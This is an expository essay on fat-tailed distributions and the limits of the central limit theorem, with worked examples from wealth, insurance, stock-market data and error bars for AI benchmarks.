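# Fat tails, the central limit theorem and forecasts of extreme technological outcomes

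## Averages, spread and tails

A quantity has a fat tail when its largest values, though rare, are big enough for a few of them to make up most of the total. Personal wealth has a fat tail, unlike human height. The past average of a fat-tailed quantity is a poor guide for forecasting, because one new observation can change it greatly.

Consider a sample of 1,000 American men whose average height is 5 feet 9 inches (about 175 cm), the national figure in Nair, Wierman and Zwart's *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*. The tallest living person, Sultan Kösen, is 251 cm tall, according to Guinness World Records' *Tallest person living*. If he joins the sample, its average height rises by less than a millimetre. Now consider 1,000 American adults whose average wealth is $696,277, the national figure in UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026*. In March 2026 Forbes estimated the fortune of Elon Musk, the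 richest person alive, at $839 billion, according to Geo News' *Musk worth $839bn in new Forbes list*. If Musk joins the second sample, its average wealth rises to about $839 million, some 1,200 times the earlier figure, and he owns more than 99.9% of the group's wealth.

### Mean, median and spread

A random variable is a quantity whose value depends on chance, such as the wealth of a person picked at random or the damage from next year's floods. Its distribution gives the probability of each value or range of values it can take. A draw is a single observed value.

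The mean, or expected value, is the average of all possible values, weighted by their probabilities. It is a property of the distribution, and in practice nobody knows it exactly. The sample average is the sum of the observed draws divided by their number, and is used to estimate the mean. The median is the value with half of the outcomes above it and half below.

The mean and the median are nearly equal for height but can differ widely for wealth. In the UBS figures, the median American adult owns $68,998, about a tenth of the mean, whereas in Belgium the mean is only one and a half times the median. The United States ranks second in the world by mean wealth and 28th by median, and Fortune (2026) reports that median wealth fell in most of the 56 markets that UBS tracks even as the mean surged. Which measure a forecaster needs depends on the purpose. A finance ministry estimating the yield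 of a flat wealth tax needs the mean, because multiplying it by the number of adults gives total wealth. Someone guessing the wealth of the next passer-by would do better with the median.

Variance measures spread as the average squared distance of the values from the mean. The standard deviation (σ, or "sigma") is the square root of the variance and has the same unit as the original quantity. Because the distances are squared, values far from the mean count much more than those near it. In the wealth sample with Musk in it, the standard deviation is about $26.5 billion. The other 1,000 people all lie well within one standard deviation of the mean, and Musk lies more than 31 above it, so the standard deviation doesn't reflect how far anyone in the group is from the mean. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) describes a milder form of the same effect. Under a bell curve,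 68% of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the mean, but when the tails are as fat as those of financial markets, the share rises to between 75% and 95%. Fatter tails therefore mean more outcomes near the mean, along with a few much further from it.

Two random variables are independent if knowing the value of one gives no information about the other. The probability that two independent events both happen is the product of their separate probabilities. Two rolls of a die are independent, but fires in two adjoining houses are not, so an insurer who multiplied their probabilities would badly underestimate the chance of paying for both.

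The last basic tool is the survival function, P(X > x), the probability that a quantity X exceeds a level x. Some authors call it the exceedance probability. It equals one half at the median and falls towards zero as x grows. The tail of a distribution is the part of this function at large values of x, and most of what follows concerns how quickly the function falls there.

### The law of large numbers

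The law of large numbers is the theorem that the average of n independent draws from one distribution approaches the distribution's mean as n grows without limit, provided the mean is finite. The variance need not be finite, as Taleb notes, but the average converges faster when it is.

A forecaster who uses past averages relies on this theorem twice. A motor insurer that sets next year's premiums from the average of 100,000 past claims assumes that this average is close to the true mean, and that next year's average, also over many claims, will be close to the same mean. Both steps need draws that are roughly independent and a distribution that stays the same from year to year. These conditions can be relaxed somewhat but not dropped. The theorem guarantees that the average converges to the true mean as the number of draws grows, but it doesn't specify whether getting close takes thirty draws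 or thirty billion.

### Thin, heavy and fat tails

Statisticians classify tails by comparing them with the exponential distribution, whose survival function is e^(-μx) for some positive constant μ (here a rate of decline, not the mean). With an exponential tail, each equal increase in x divides the probability of exceeding x by the same factor. For example, if one loss in ten exceeds $1 million and one in a hundred exceeds $2 million, then one in a thousand exceeds $3 million.

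A tail is thin if it falls at least as fast as some exponential, and heavy if it falls more slowly than every exponential. Formally, Nair and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if, for every μ > 0, the ratio of P(X > x) to e^(-μx) is unbounded as x goes to infinity. They use the exponential as the boundary because, they argue, distributions on either side behave differently and require different mathematics.

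A fat tail is a heavy tail that follows a power law, which means that P(X > x) is proportional to x^(-α) for large x, where α is the tail exponent. Some heavy tails don't follow a power law, so they are not fat. Under a power law, each doubling of x, rather than each fixed step, divides the remaining probability by a constant factor of 2^α. The smaller α is, the more the extreme values dominate.

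Authors define these terms differently, so readers have to check the definitions in each book. Nair and colleagues say that five people from different communities would probably give five different definitions of "heavy-tailed". The statistician John D. Cook, reviewing a monograph on the subject, calls common usage between the clearest cases "fuzzy". AI Safety Book's *Long-Tailed and Thin-Tailed Distributions*, an appendix to a textbook on AI risk, uses "long-tailed" as the opposite of "thin-tailed". Taleb avoids both "heavy" and "long". He calls a tail "thick" when it exceeds that of the bell curve by a standard measure, and reserves "fat" for extremely thick tails, including power laws. His statements about fat tails therefore sometimes cover more than power laws, whereas "fat tail" below refers only to power laws.

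### The normal, log-normal and Pareto distributions

The mean and standard deviation completely describe a normal distribution, or bell curve, and its tails are very thin. A draw exceeds the mean by more than three standard deviations about once in 740 draws (probability 0.00135), and by more than six about once in a billion. Adult height is approximately normal. QuantEcon's *Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, a teaching text for economists, illustrates the thin tails with the fact that nobody has heard of a person 20 metres tall, in a world of eight billion people. According to the same text, a common rule of thumb in statistics is to disregard anything beyond four or five standard deviations, but the rule works only when the tails are light.

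A quantity has a log-normal distribution when its logarithm is normally distributed. Such quantities arise when many independent factors multiply one another, as yearly growth rates do in the value of an investment. The tail is heavy but not fat. Taleb says the log-normal can mislead people who use it, because it behaves like a thin-tailed distribution when its variance is low and like a very thick-tailed one when its variance is high. This shows in the ratio of the mean to the median, which equals e^(s²/2), where s is the standard deviation of the logarithm. The mean exceeds the median by half a percent when s = 0.1 and is ten times the median when s = 2.15, roughly the ratio for American wealth.

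The Pareto distribution is the simplest power law. It has a minimum value L, and above that minimum

P(X > x) = (L/x)^α.

The Pareto distribution is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, who found over a century ago that the richest 20% of Italy's population held 80% of its property. When α is above 1, the top fraction p of the population holds a share p^(1-1/α) of the total. With α = 1.2, the richest fifth holds 76% and the richest hundredth 46%, while with α = 3 the shares are 34% and 5%.

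The three tails differ most clearly in how much rarer an event becomes when its size doubles. The table gives the factor by which the probability falls. Size is measured in standard deviations above the mean for the normal distribution and in multiples of L for the Pareto distributions.

| Size doubles from … to … | Normal | Pareto, α = 3 | Pareto, α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 7 | 8 | 2.3 |
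| 2 to 4 | 720 | 8 | 2.3 |
| 3 to 6 | 1.4 million | 8 | 2.3 |
| 4 to 8 | 51 billion | 8 | 2.3 |

In the first row, the normal distribution and the Pareto distribution with α = 3 hardly differ, so a forecaster who has seen only moderate events could easily mistake one for the other. In the fourth row, they differ by a factor of several billion. The log-normal lies between them. With s = 1, an event of 20 times the median is about 8 times rarer than one of 10 times the median, as it would be under a power law with α = 3. But an event of 2,000 times the median is about 170 times rarer than one of 1,000 times the median.

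The same arithmetic shows whether a large total is more likely to come from one very large draw or two smaller ones. Under a normal distribution, two independent draws both exceed three standard deviations with a probability of about 1.8 in a million, some 1,800 times the probability that a single draw exceeds six. Under a Pareto distribution with tail exponent α, if a draw exceeds some level K with probability q, two independent draws both exceed K with probability q², and a single draw exceeds 2K with probability q/2^α. The single draw is therefore more likely when q is below 1/2^α, which is one in eight for α = 3. In Taleb's example, if two people's heights add up to 4.1 metres, the most probable split is 2.05 metres each, but if their wealth adds up to $36 million, the most probable split is closer to $35,999,000 and $1,000. The monograph that Cook reviewed calls this the principle of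 a single big jump. It holds for all the heavy-tailed distributions in common use, including the log-normal.

Heavy tails are common. Nair and colleagues list many examples, including the sizes of cities, earthquakes and computer files. They also report that researchers have repeatedly used flawed statistics to claim that heavy tails occur throughout a field, and that later work has confirmed some of these claims and refuted others. The refuted claims include those about the electric power network and the graph of the internet.

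### When the mean and the variance exist

The law of large numbers requires a finite mean, and a fat-tailed quantity may not have one. The Pareto distribution makes it possible to see exactly when. The mean of a positive quantity equals the area under its survival function. Between 0 and L the survival function is 1, because every draw is at least L, and this part contributes an area of L. The part above L contributes the integral of (L/x)^α from L to infinity, which is L/(α-1) if α exceeds 1. The sum is

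mean = L + L/(α-1) = αL/(α-1).

The mean is 1.5L when α = 3, 6L when α = 1.2, and 11L when α = 1.1. It grows without limit as α falls toward 1, and is infinite when α is 1 or below.

Dividing the area under the survival function above L into bands, from L to 2L, from 2L to 4L, and so on, shows why. Each band is twice as wide as the one before it, but the survival function is lower by a factor of 2^α, so the band's area is 2^(1-α) times that of the previous band. For α = 3 this ratio is a quarter, and the bands soon become negligible. For α = 1.2 it is 0.87, so very distant bands still matter. About one draw in 4,000 exceeds 1,000L, but these draws account for a quarter of the mean, and a sample of a few hundred will usually contain none of them. For α = 1 all the bands have the same area, so their sum has no limit.

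Variance depends on the squares of outcomes. Doubling an outcome quadruples its square while the probability falls by a factor of 2^α, so larger outcomes contribute less to the variance only if α exceeds 2. More generally, the k-th moment, which is the mean of X^k, is finite under a power-law tail only if α exceeds k. When α is above 2, both the mean and the variance are finite. When α is above 1 but no higher than 2, the mean is finite and the variance is infinite. When α is 1 or below, neither is finite, and Taleb calls this class "the Fuhgetaboudit". The normal and log-normal distributions have finite moments of every order.

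No fortune can exceed the wealth of the world, and a cap like this makes an otherwise infinite mean finite. But the mean then depends on where the cap is. For a Pareto quantity with α = 1 and minimum value L, a cap at 1,000L gives a mean of 7.9L and a cap at one million L gives 14.8L. Ordinary observations give almost no information about the right cap. Any sample average will still be finite, and a forecaster can't tell from it alone that a larger sample would probably have produced a higher one.

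The most familiar kind of forecast is a past average with error bars of about two standard deviations on either side. The average requires a finite mean and enough data for the law of large numbers to take effect. The error bars also require a finite variance and errors that follow a bell curve. Forecasters usually justify the bell curve by the central limit theorem, under which suitably scaled sums of many independent draws with finite variance approach a normal distribution. Height meets all of these conditions. For the profits of new inventions or the damage from technological accidents, assuming these conditions means making claims about a tail that few people have observed. When can a forecast rely on past averages and bell-curve error bars?

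## What the central limit theorem requires

The central limit theorem concerns the sum of many draws or, equivalently, their average. Suppose that X₁, …, Xₙ are independent draws from one distribution whose mean is μ and whose variance σ² is finite and above zero, and let S be their sum. Then for any two fixed numbers a and b,

P(a ≤ (S - nμ)/(σ√n) ≤ b) → P(a ≤ Z ≤ b) as n → ∞,

where Z has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Subtracting nμ centres the sum on zero, and dividing by σ√n keeps its spread constant as n grows. For large n, the sum is therefore roughly normal with standard deviation σ√n, and the average is roughly normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ/√n. The law of large numbers gives the value that the average approaches, and the central limit theorem gives the size and shape of the remaining error.

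Under the theorem, sums and averages become normal, but individual outcomes don't. A histogram of a million fortunes looks more like the true distribution of wealth than a histogram of a thousand does, but it looks no more like a bell curve.

### The conditions

Independence matters because it allows errors to cancel. The variances of independent draws add, so the sum of n draws, each with variance σ², has a variance of nσ² and a standard deviation that grows only as √n. If all the draws were equal, nothing would cancel, and the average would have the same distribution as a single draw.

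The central limit theorem, like the law of large numbers, also requires the distribution to stay the same over time. Bouchaud and Potters, in *Theory of Financial Risk*, call this assumption a "bet" that is very reasonable for roulette and much less justified for financial markets.

The variance must be finite because the standard deviation, σ, sets the scale of the error. When the variance is infinite, a few draws can dominate the sum no matter how many draws are added, and the limiting distribution, if one exists, is usually not a bell curve.

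Finally, n must be large, and how large depends on the shape of the original distribution, including its skewness and excess kurtosis. Skewness measures asymmetry and is the mean cubed deviation divided by σ³. Excess kurtosis measures the weight of the tails using fourth powers of the deviations, and is zero for a normal distribution. Adding n independent draws divides the skewness by √n and the excess kurtosis by n, if both are finite. Higher-order measures of shape shrink even faster, so as n grows only the mean and variance are left, and a distribution with no other features is normal. Bouchaud and Potters say this is basically the content of the theorem.

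They also derive a rough rule for skewed distributions, that n must be much larger than the square of the skewness. This means much more than 4 draws for an exponential distribution, whose skewness is 2, and much more than a million for a log-normal distribution as unequal as American wealth (s = 2.15). Under a power law with α between 2 and 3, the theorem still holds, but the skewness is infinite, so the rule doesn't give a sample size.

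### Draws that differ from one another

In 1922 the Finnish mathematician Jarl Waldemar Lindeberg published a version of the theorem for independent draws from different distributions. His condition limits how much of the sum's variance can come from large deviations in single draws. A deviation counts as large if it exceeds some fixed fraction, such as 1%, of the sum's standard deviation. Whatever fraction is chosen, the share of the variance that comes from large deviations must fall to zero as the number of draws grows. The largest share contributed by any one draw therefore also falls to zero.

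Suppose the draws have the same shape but different spreads. If their variances are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n, the last draw contributes 2/(n+1) of the total variance. That share is 2% for n = 99 and keeps falling as n grows, so the sum becomes normal. If the variances are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the latest draw always contributes just over half of the total variance, and the sum never becomes normal unless the draws themselves are. Bouchaud and Potters give a less obvious example of failure, in which the variances follow a power law with an exponent below 1.

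The condition often fails in budgets. A government might add up the cost overruns of 200 road repairs, each with a standard deviation of $1 million, and of one nuclear power station with a standard deviation of $500 million. The sum has 201 terms, but the power station accounts for 99.9% of its variance. The total overrun therefore has nearly the same distribution as the power station's, whether or not that is normal.

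### What forecasters take from the theorem

The most common use of the theorem is the error bar that shrinks as 1/√n. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends it for benchmarks, the sets of test questions used to measure AI models. Miller treats the questions as draws from a much larger imaginary population, so that a model's score is an average with a standard error. One of his fictional models answers 65.5% of 5,000 mathematics questions correctly. The standard error is √(0.655 × 0.345/5,000), or 0.7 percentage points, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 times as far, or 1.3 points, on either side of the score. With 50 questions, a hundredth as many, the interval would extend 13 points, ten times as far.

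A score between 0 and 1 always has a finite variance, so a benchmark can fail the theorem's conditions only if it has too few questions or if the scores depend on one another. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the effect of having few questions by simulation. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, generated 200 sets of answers for each accuracy at each of four sample sizes, and counted how often the theorem's 95% confidence interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, it did so only 92.5% of the time. The error is worse when a model gets a perfect score. If it answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the estimated standard error is zero, and the interval shrinks to the single point 100%. A Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, one of the two replacements they recommend, runs from 84% to 99.9% for the same score.

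Forecasters also rely on the theorem when they add many small estimates. Suppose a project has 100 tasks, and the time estimates are right on average but each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 days. The error in the total then has a standard deviation of 20 days, not 200, and is nearly normal even if the individual errors are moderately skewed. The project has a 95% chance of finishing within about 39 days of the planned date.

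Many forecasters assume normal errors without a sum of this kind to justify the assumption. In *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, Makridakis and Taleb (2009) compare games of chance with real data. For ten flips of a coin, the exact probability of five heads is 0.246, and the normal approximation gives 0.248. Ten flips are enough for a close approximation because the theorem's conditions hold: the flips are independent and the probability of heads is constant. They then took the Dow Jones index of American shares from 1900 to 2007 and used each day's value as the forecast for the next. Of 29,339 daily errors, 184 lay more than four standard deviations from the mean, compared with about two expected under a normal distribution. The standard deviation of the daily changes also varied, from 0.65% in the 1960s to 1.85% in the 1930s.

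Daily temperatures in Paris came much closer to a bell curve. Makridakis and Taleb count 175 day-to-day changes beyond three standard deviations and say a normal distribution would produce 69. But a normal distribution puts 0.27% of changes that far out, which is 106 of some 39,400 days, so there is still an excess, but a smaller one than they state.

Neither result contradicts the theorem, because one day's change isn't necessarily a sum of many small independent parts. A more direct test is to add up the daily changes over a week or a month. If the daily changes were independent and had a finite fourth moment, the excess kurtosis of monthly changes in the index would be about a twentieth of the daily figure. Makridakis and Taleb report that the kurtosis fell for the temperatures but didn't change for the shares. Either the tails of share prices are too fat for the kurtosis to settle, or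 turbulent days come in clusters, or both. They conclude that forecasters can't reliably assess uncertainty in such series. Their data support only the narrower conclusion that forecasters can't do so by assuming independent normal errors of constant variance.

### The centre and the tail

The theorem keeps a and b fixed as n grows, and the error in the probability goes to zero for any such range of standard deviations. But an absolute error of 0.001 matters little for an event with a probability of 0.3 and is very serious for one with a probability of 0.0002, because the error is five times as large as the probability itself. For ten coin flips, the normal approximation is within 1% of the right probability for five heads, but for ten heads it gives one in 450 when the right answer is one in 1,024.

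The normal approximation overstates the probability of the extreme event in the coin example, but it greatly understates the probability of extreme events when the draws are fat-tailed, even if the variance is finite and the theorem holds. S. V. Nagaev worked out by how much, building on work that his brother A. V. Nagaev had begun in the 1960s. In *On a property of sums of independent random variables*, A. V. Nagaev (1977) described a class of distributions for which, for large enough x, the probability that a sum of n draws exceeds x is n times the probability that a single draw does. S. V. Nagaev (1979) gives the general treatment in *Large Deviations of Sums of Independent Random Variables*.

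Mikosch and Yslas (2019), in *Gumbel and Fréchet convergence of the maxima of independent random walks*, give the result in a form that covers the centre and the tail together. Take independent draws with mean 0, variance 1 and a power-law tail with α above 2. Then for x of at least √n, as n grows,

P(S > x) ≈ P(Z > x/√n) + n·P(X > x).

The first term is the bell curve. The second is approximately the probability that one of the n draws exceeds x by itself. The bell curve falls much faster than any power law, so the second term dominates once x is large enough. Stonner (2026), in *Large deviations for the branching random walk with heavy-tailed associated random walk*, explains this by the principle of a single big jump, which the previous section applied to two draws. The most likely way for a long sum to end up far from its mean is for one term to be enormous while the others stay ordinary.

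For example, the sum of 1,000 draws from a Pareto distribution with α = 3 has a mean of 1,500L and a standard deviation of 27.4L. The table gives the two terms for sums at various distances above the mean.

| Standard deviations above the mean | Bell-curve term | Single-draw term |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 180 |
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 590 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 4,600 |

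The bell curve accounts for most of the probability at two standard deviations, but a forecaster who relied on it at six would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 200,000. The sum's tail falls at the same rate as the tail of a single draw, so doubling a very large deviation makes it only about 8 times rarer.

For large n, the two terms cross at about √((α-2) ln n) standard deviations of the sum, where ln is the natural logarithm. With α = 3, this is 2.6 for a thousand draws, 3.7 for a million and 4.6 for a billion. Taleb calls this pace "excruciatingly slow". With thin tails, the region in which the bell curve is accurate grows at least as fast as n^(1/6), so it becomes at least ten times wider from a thousand draws to a billion. For the log-normal, which lies in between, the number of standard deviations beyond which the bell curve fails grows roughly as ln n. Mikosch and Yslas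 note an intermediate range in which neither the bell curve nor the single-draw formula is accurate.

A forecaster who sums 1,000 fat-tailed losses with finite variance can therefore use the bell curve for an approximate 95% range, but not for the probability of a total expected once in a million years. The central region, where the bell curve is accurate, contains nearly all the probability, and its share approaches one as the number of losses grows. But the totals that would bankrupt an insurer lie outside that region, where the probability depends on the tail of the distribution of a single loss.

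### When the draws are correlated

Draws can also fail to be independent. The correlation ρ between two draws is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they move in perfect step. Suppose that n draws each have variance σ² and that every pair has the same correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is the total of the covariances of all ordered pairs, counting each draw's pair with itself. There are n pairs of a draw with itself, each contributing σ², and n(n-1) pairs of different draws, each contributing ρσ². The average is the sum divided by n, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by n²:

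Var(average) = [nσ² + n(n-1)ρσ²]/n² = σ²[1/n + (1-1/n)ρ].

With ρ = 0, this is σ²/n. With ρ = 0.1 and n = 100, the bracket is 0.01 + 0.099 = 0.109, so the average has the same variance as an average of 1/0.109, or about nine, independent draws. As n grows, the 1/n terms vanish but ρ remains, so with ρ = 0.1 even a million draws carry no more information about the mean than ten independent ones. The next table gives the equivalent number of independent draws for other cases.

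| Correlation | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | No limit on n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

A constant correlation usually comes from a shared cause. The harvests of 100 farms in one region depend partly on each farm's own luck and partly on the weather they share. Averaging more farms cancels out the luck but not the weather, so the average approaches the mean for that year's weather rather than the long-run mean. Across years, the distribution of the average approaches that of the weather's effect, so the average has a fat tail if the weather's effect does. AI systems that run on the same model can also fail from a shared cause.

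A forecaster can't detect the correlation from a single year's data, because all 100 harvests had the same weather and differ only through each farm's own luck. With ρ = 0.1, the usual formula applied to these harvests would give an error bar about three and a half times too narrow. Estimating ρ requires data from several years, or some knowledge of what the draws have in common.

The same limit applies to expert opinion. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, modelled sources whose estimation errors are correlated, mainly under a joint normal distribution. They found that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on precision "tend to be remarkably low". A survey of 100 specialists who have read the same papers and trust the same data may be little more informative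 than a survey of ten.

### Which kinds of dependence the theorem tolerates

More data still helps if the correlation stays within small groups. Reading benchmarks often include several questions about one passage, and a model that misinterprets the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller used results from Anthropic's models to compare ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which allow for correlation within a group. The clustered error was three times as large on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, so those questions provided about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading benchmark, the clustered error was 10% larger. As long as the passages are independent of one another and none has too many questions, adding passages narrows the error bar at the usual rate, and the distribution of the average still approaches a normal distribution.

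A process in time is mixing if observations far enough apart are nearly independent. If today is unusually warm, tomorrow probably will be too, but the same day next year is hardly more likely to be. A central limit theorem also holds for mixing processes if dependence fades fast enough and the tails aren't too heavy. Suppose the correlation between neighbouring observations is 0.5 and halves with each further step. The variance of a long average is then three times what it would be under independence, so the average of 365 daily values is about as precise as the average of 122 independent ones. Quadrupling the data still halves the width of the error bar.

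Martingales allow another kind of dependence. A martingale is a running total in which each new step has an expected value of zero given everything that came before, like a gambler's winnings in a series of fair bets. The size of each bet may depend on past results, so the steps don't have to be independent. With suitable scaling, the total still approaches a normal distribution if no single step dominates and the accumulated variance grows at a predictable rate.

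With long memory, correlations fade so slowly that their sum grows without limit. If the correlation between observations k steps apart falls as k^(-0.4), the standard error shrinks only as n^(-0.2), and halving it takes 32 times as much data instead of four times. The average still approaches the mean, but the usual 1/√n error bar understates the error by a growing factor as the sample grows, and the limiting distribution need not be normal. With a shared cause, the error stops shrinking altogether.

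Zero correlation does not guarantee a bell curve either. Suppose a whole period is randomly either calm or turbulent, and each day's change is then equally likely to be up or down. The daily changes are uncorrelated, and the variance of their average is the usual σ²/n. But the average follows a mixture of two bell curves, a narrow one for calm periods and a wide one for turbulent periods, which produces more extreme values than a single bell curve with the same variance. If calm and turbulent days alternate often enough within the sample, the distribution of the average approaches a single bell curve. But turbulence can last for months. Makridakis and Taleb report that 52.7% of the Dow Jones index's daily changes between 15 September and 1 December 2008 were more than three standard deviations from the mean.

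## What happens when the variance is infinite

Infinite variance is a property of a distribution, and we never observe it in data because any finite set of numbers has a finite variance. When a distribution has infinite variance, the sample variance (the variance calculated from the observed draws) tends to rise in jumps as the sample grows, instead of approaching a fixed value.

The largest of n draws from a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 is typically near n^(1/α) times the minimum value L, which is the level a single draw exceeds with probability 1/n. Among 1,000 draws, the largest is typically about 100L, so it alone adds about 10,000L²/1,000 = 10L² to the sample variance. Among a million draws, it is about 10,000L and adds about 100L². The sample variance jumps with each record draw, then drifts down as ordinary draws dilute it, until a still larger draw arrives. A forecaster who checks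 the sample variance between jumps may think it is settling.

In *The Variation of Certain Speculative Prices* (1963), the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot plotted the running average of squared daily changes in cotton prices from two starting dates, in August and September 1900. Neither curve seemed to approach a limit. Such a plot can't prove that the variance is infinite, because a tail exponent slightly above 2, or a mixture of calm and turbulent years, produces similar jumps in the running average.

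Forecasters usually fit a forecast by minimising its expected squared error. This also fails when the variance is infinite, because every forecast then has an infinite expected squared error and the criterion can't rank them. Mandelbrot traces this objection to the French statistician Bienaymé, who raised it in 1853, and suggests minimising the absolute error instead. The expected absolute error is finite as long as α exceeds 1.

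### The generalised central limit theorem

Sums of draws with infinite variance can still have a limiting shape. Suppose that for large x

P(X > x) ≈ C₊x^(-α) and P(X < -x) ≈ C₋x^(-α),

where α lies between 0 and 2 and at least one of the constants C₊ and C₋ is above zero. If S is the sum of n independent draws, there are centring constants bₙ for which the distribution of

(S - bₙ)/n^(1/α)

approaches a stable distribution with the same α. When α exceeds 1, bₙ is n times the mean, as in the ordinary theorem. The limit's asymmetry depends on (C₊ - C₋)/(C₊ + C₋), which is 1 for a quantity with a fat tail only on the right, such as wealth, and 0 when the two tails are equally fat.

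A distribution is stable if adding independent copies changes only its location and width, not its shape. Only stable distributions can be the limits of scaled sums of independent draws from a single distribution. A sum of 2n draws consists of two independent sums of n draws, and if n is large, all three have nearly the limiting shape. Adding two independent copies of the limiting distribution must therefore give the same shape. The normal distribution is the only stable distribution with a finite variance. Paul Lévy described the other stable distributions in 1925, and Boris Gnedenko and Andrey Kolmogorov later set out the full theorem in a textbook.

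When two independent quantities with widths s₁ and s₂ follow stable distributions with the same exponent α, the width s of their sum satisfies s^α = s₁^α + s₂^α. The normal distribution is the case α = 2. Adding two quantities of equal width therefore multiplies the width by 1.41 for the normal distribution, by 1.50 for α = 1.7 and by 4 for α = 0.5. All stable distributions except the normal have power-law tails. Only the normal, the Cauchy distribution (α = 1) and a one-sided distribution with α = 0.5 have densities with a simple formula.

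The scale n^(1/α) is also the typical size of the largest of the n draws. When α is above 2, the largest draw is small compared with the sum's fluctuations, which are on the scale of √n. When α is below 2, it is comparable in size to the sum's fluctuations, however many draws there are.

For some distributions, the scaled sum has no limiting distribution. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each toss. The prizes can only be powers of two, so their survival function falls in steps instead of following a smooth power law. As a result, the distribution of the total winnings, suitably scaled, keeps changing shape as the number of games grows.

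### From slow convergence to none

With independent draws, the typical error of an average is the width of the sum divided by n, so it scales as n^(1/α - 1) when α is below 2 and as 1/√n when α is above 2. The table shows how collecting 100 times as much data changes this error.

| Tail exponent | Width of the sum grows as | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | n^0.5 | falls by a factor of 10 |
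| 1.7 | n^0.59 | falls by a factor of 6.7 |
| 1.5 | n^0.67 | falls by a factor of 4.6 |
| 1.2 | n^0.83 | falls by a factor of 2.2 |
| 1 (Cauchy) | n | no mean; spread unchanged |
| 0.5 | n² | no mean; spread grows by a factor of 100 |

When α is exactly 2, the variance is infinite, but the sum still approaches a normal distribution. Its width grows as √(n ln n) instead of √n.

For α between 1 and 2, the sample average converges to the true mean, so the law of large numbers holds. But the error is not normally distributed, and for a positive quantity it is not symmetric either. In a large sample, the average of a positive fat-tailed quantity falls below the true mean with a probability of about 1/α, which is 67% for α = 1.5 and 83% for α = 1.2. This happens because most samples lack the rare huge draws that account for much of the mean, while samples that contain one overshoot it by a wide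 margin.

When α is at or below 1, a positive quantity has no finite mean for the sample average to approach. The average of n Pareto draws grows roughly as ln n when α = 1 and in proportion to n when α = 0.5. According to an article in American Scientist, whatever average you calculate, you can get a higher one by taking a bigger sample.

Pooling risks can do harm when the variance is infinite. If losses have α = 0.5, an insurer with 100 independent policies faces a typical loss per policy about 100 times that of an insurer with one policy. If α = 1.5, pooling still helps, but 100 policies reduce the uncertainty per policy only by a factor of about 4.6.

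### The Cauchy distribution

Suppose a lamp one metre from an endless straight wall shines a narrow beam towards it at a random angle. The position of the spot of light, measured in metres from the point on the wall nearest the lamp, has a Cauchy distribution with density 1/[π(1 + x²)]. For large x, the probability that the spot lies more than x metres to the right of that point is close to 1/(πx), so α = 1.

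The average of any number of independent Cauchy draws has exactly the same distribution as a single draw. This follows from the rule for widths, because the widths add when α = 1. The sum of a million draws is a million times as wide as one draw, and dividing by a million restores the original width. The average position of a million spots has a 50% chance of lying more than one metre from the centre and a 6% chance of lying more than ten metres from it, the same chances as for a single spot.

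The distribution is symmetric about zero but has no mean, because the two halves of the integral that defines the mean are both infinite and can't cancel. Its median is zero. The sample median of a million draws has a standard error of only 0.0016 metres, so it locates the centre of the distribution very precisely, even though the average of the same draws does not.

### One large draw

The principle of a single big jump, which for finite variance applies only to totals far from the mean, has a wider reach when α is below 2. For a positive quantity, the bell-curve term in the earlier formula for large totals drops out, and only the single-draw term remains:

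P(S > x) ≈ n·P(X > x),

with S measured from its mean if the mean exists. To see why, write p for P(X > x). At least one of the n draws exceeds x with probability 1 - (1 - p)ⁿ, which is close to np when np is small. To reach x without such a draw, the sum would typically need two or more unusually large draws at once, and the probability of this is of the order of (np)².

For example, 1,000 Pareto draws with α = 1.5 have an expected total of 3,000L. The chance that the total exceeds this by 10,000L or more is about 1,000 × 10,000^(-1.5), or one in 1,000. Such an excess usually comes from a single draw of around 10,000L.

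Even a total of ordinary size depends on its largest draw. Mandelbrot notes that when the variance is infinite, the ratio of the largest deviation to the total deviation doesn't shrink to zero as the number of draws grows, as it does under a normal limit. For a positive quantity with α = 0.5, the total is on average about twice its largest draw, whether there are a thousand draws or a billion.

The same reasoning explains the earlier contrast between two people with a combined height of 4.1 metres and two with a combined wealth of $36 million. If heights are normal with a mean of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 7.5 cm, two people of 205 cm are each four standard deviations above the mean. One person of 175 cm and one of 235 cm reach the same total, but the taller one is eight standard deviations above the mean. The probability density depends on the sum of the squared deviations, which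 is 32 for the equal split and 64 for the unequal one, so the equal split is e^16, or about 9 million, times as likely.

If two fortunes a and b are both in the tail, their joint density is proportional to (ab)^(-(α+1)). For a fixed total, the product ab is largest when the fortunes are equal, so an equal split is the least likely. With α = 1.2, a split of $35 million and $1 million is over 130 times as likely as $18 million each. Mandelbrot describes the general pattern, in which the probable values of one of the two terms cluster near zero and near the whole total when that total is large. As α approaches 2, a third cluster appears at half the total and gradually replaces the other two.

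Taleb concludes that nobody should write an uncapped insurance policy against a risk of this kind. Classical risk theory assumed that large losses build up from many claims, which gives an insurer some protection through diversification.

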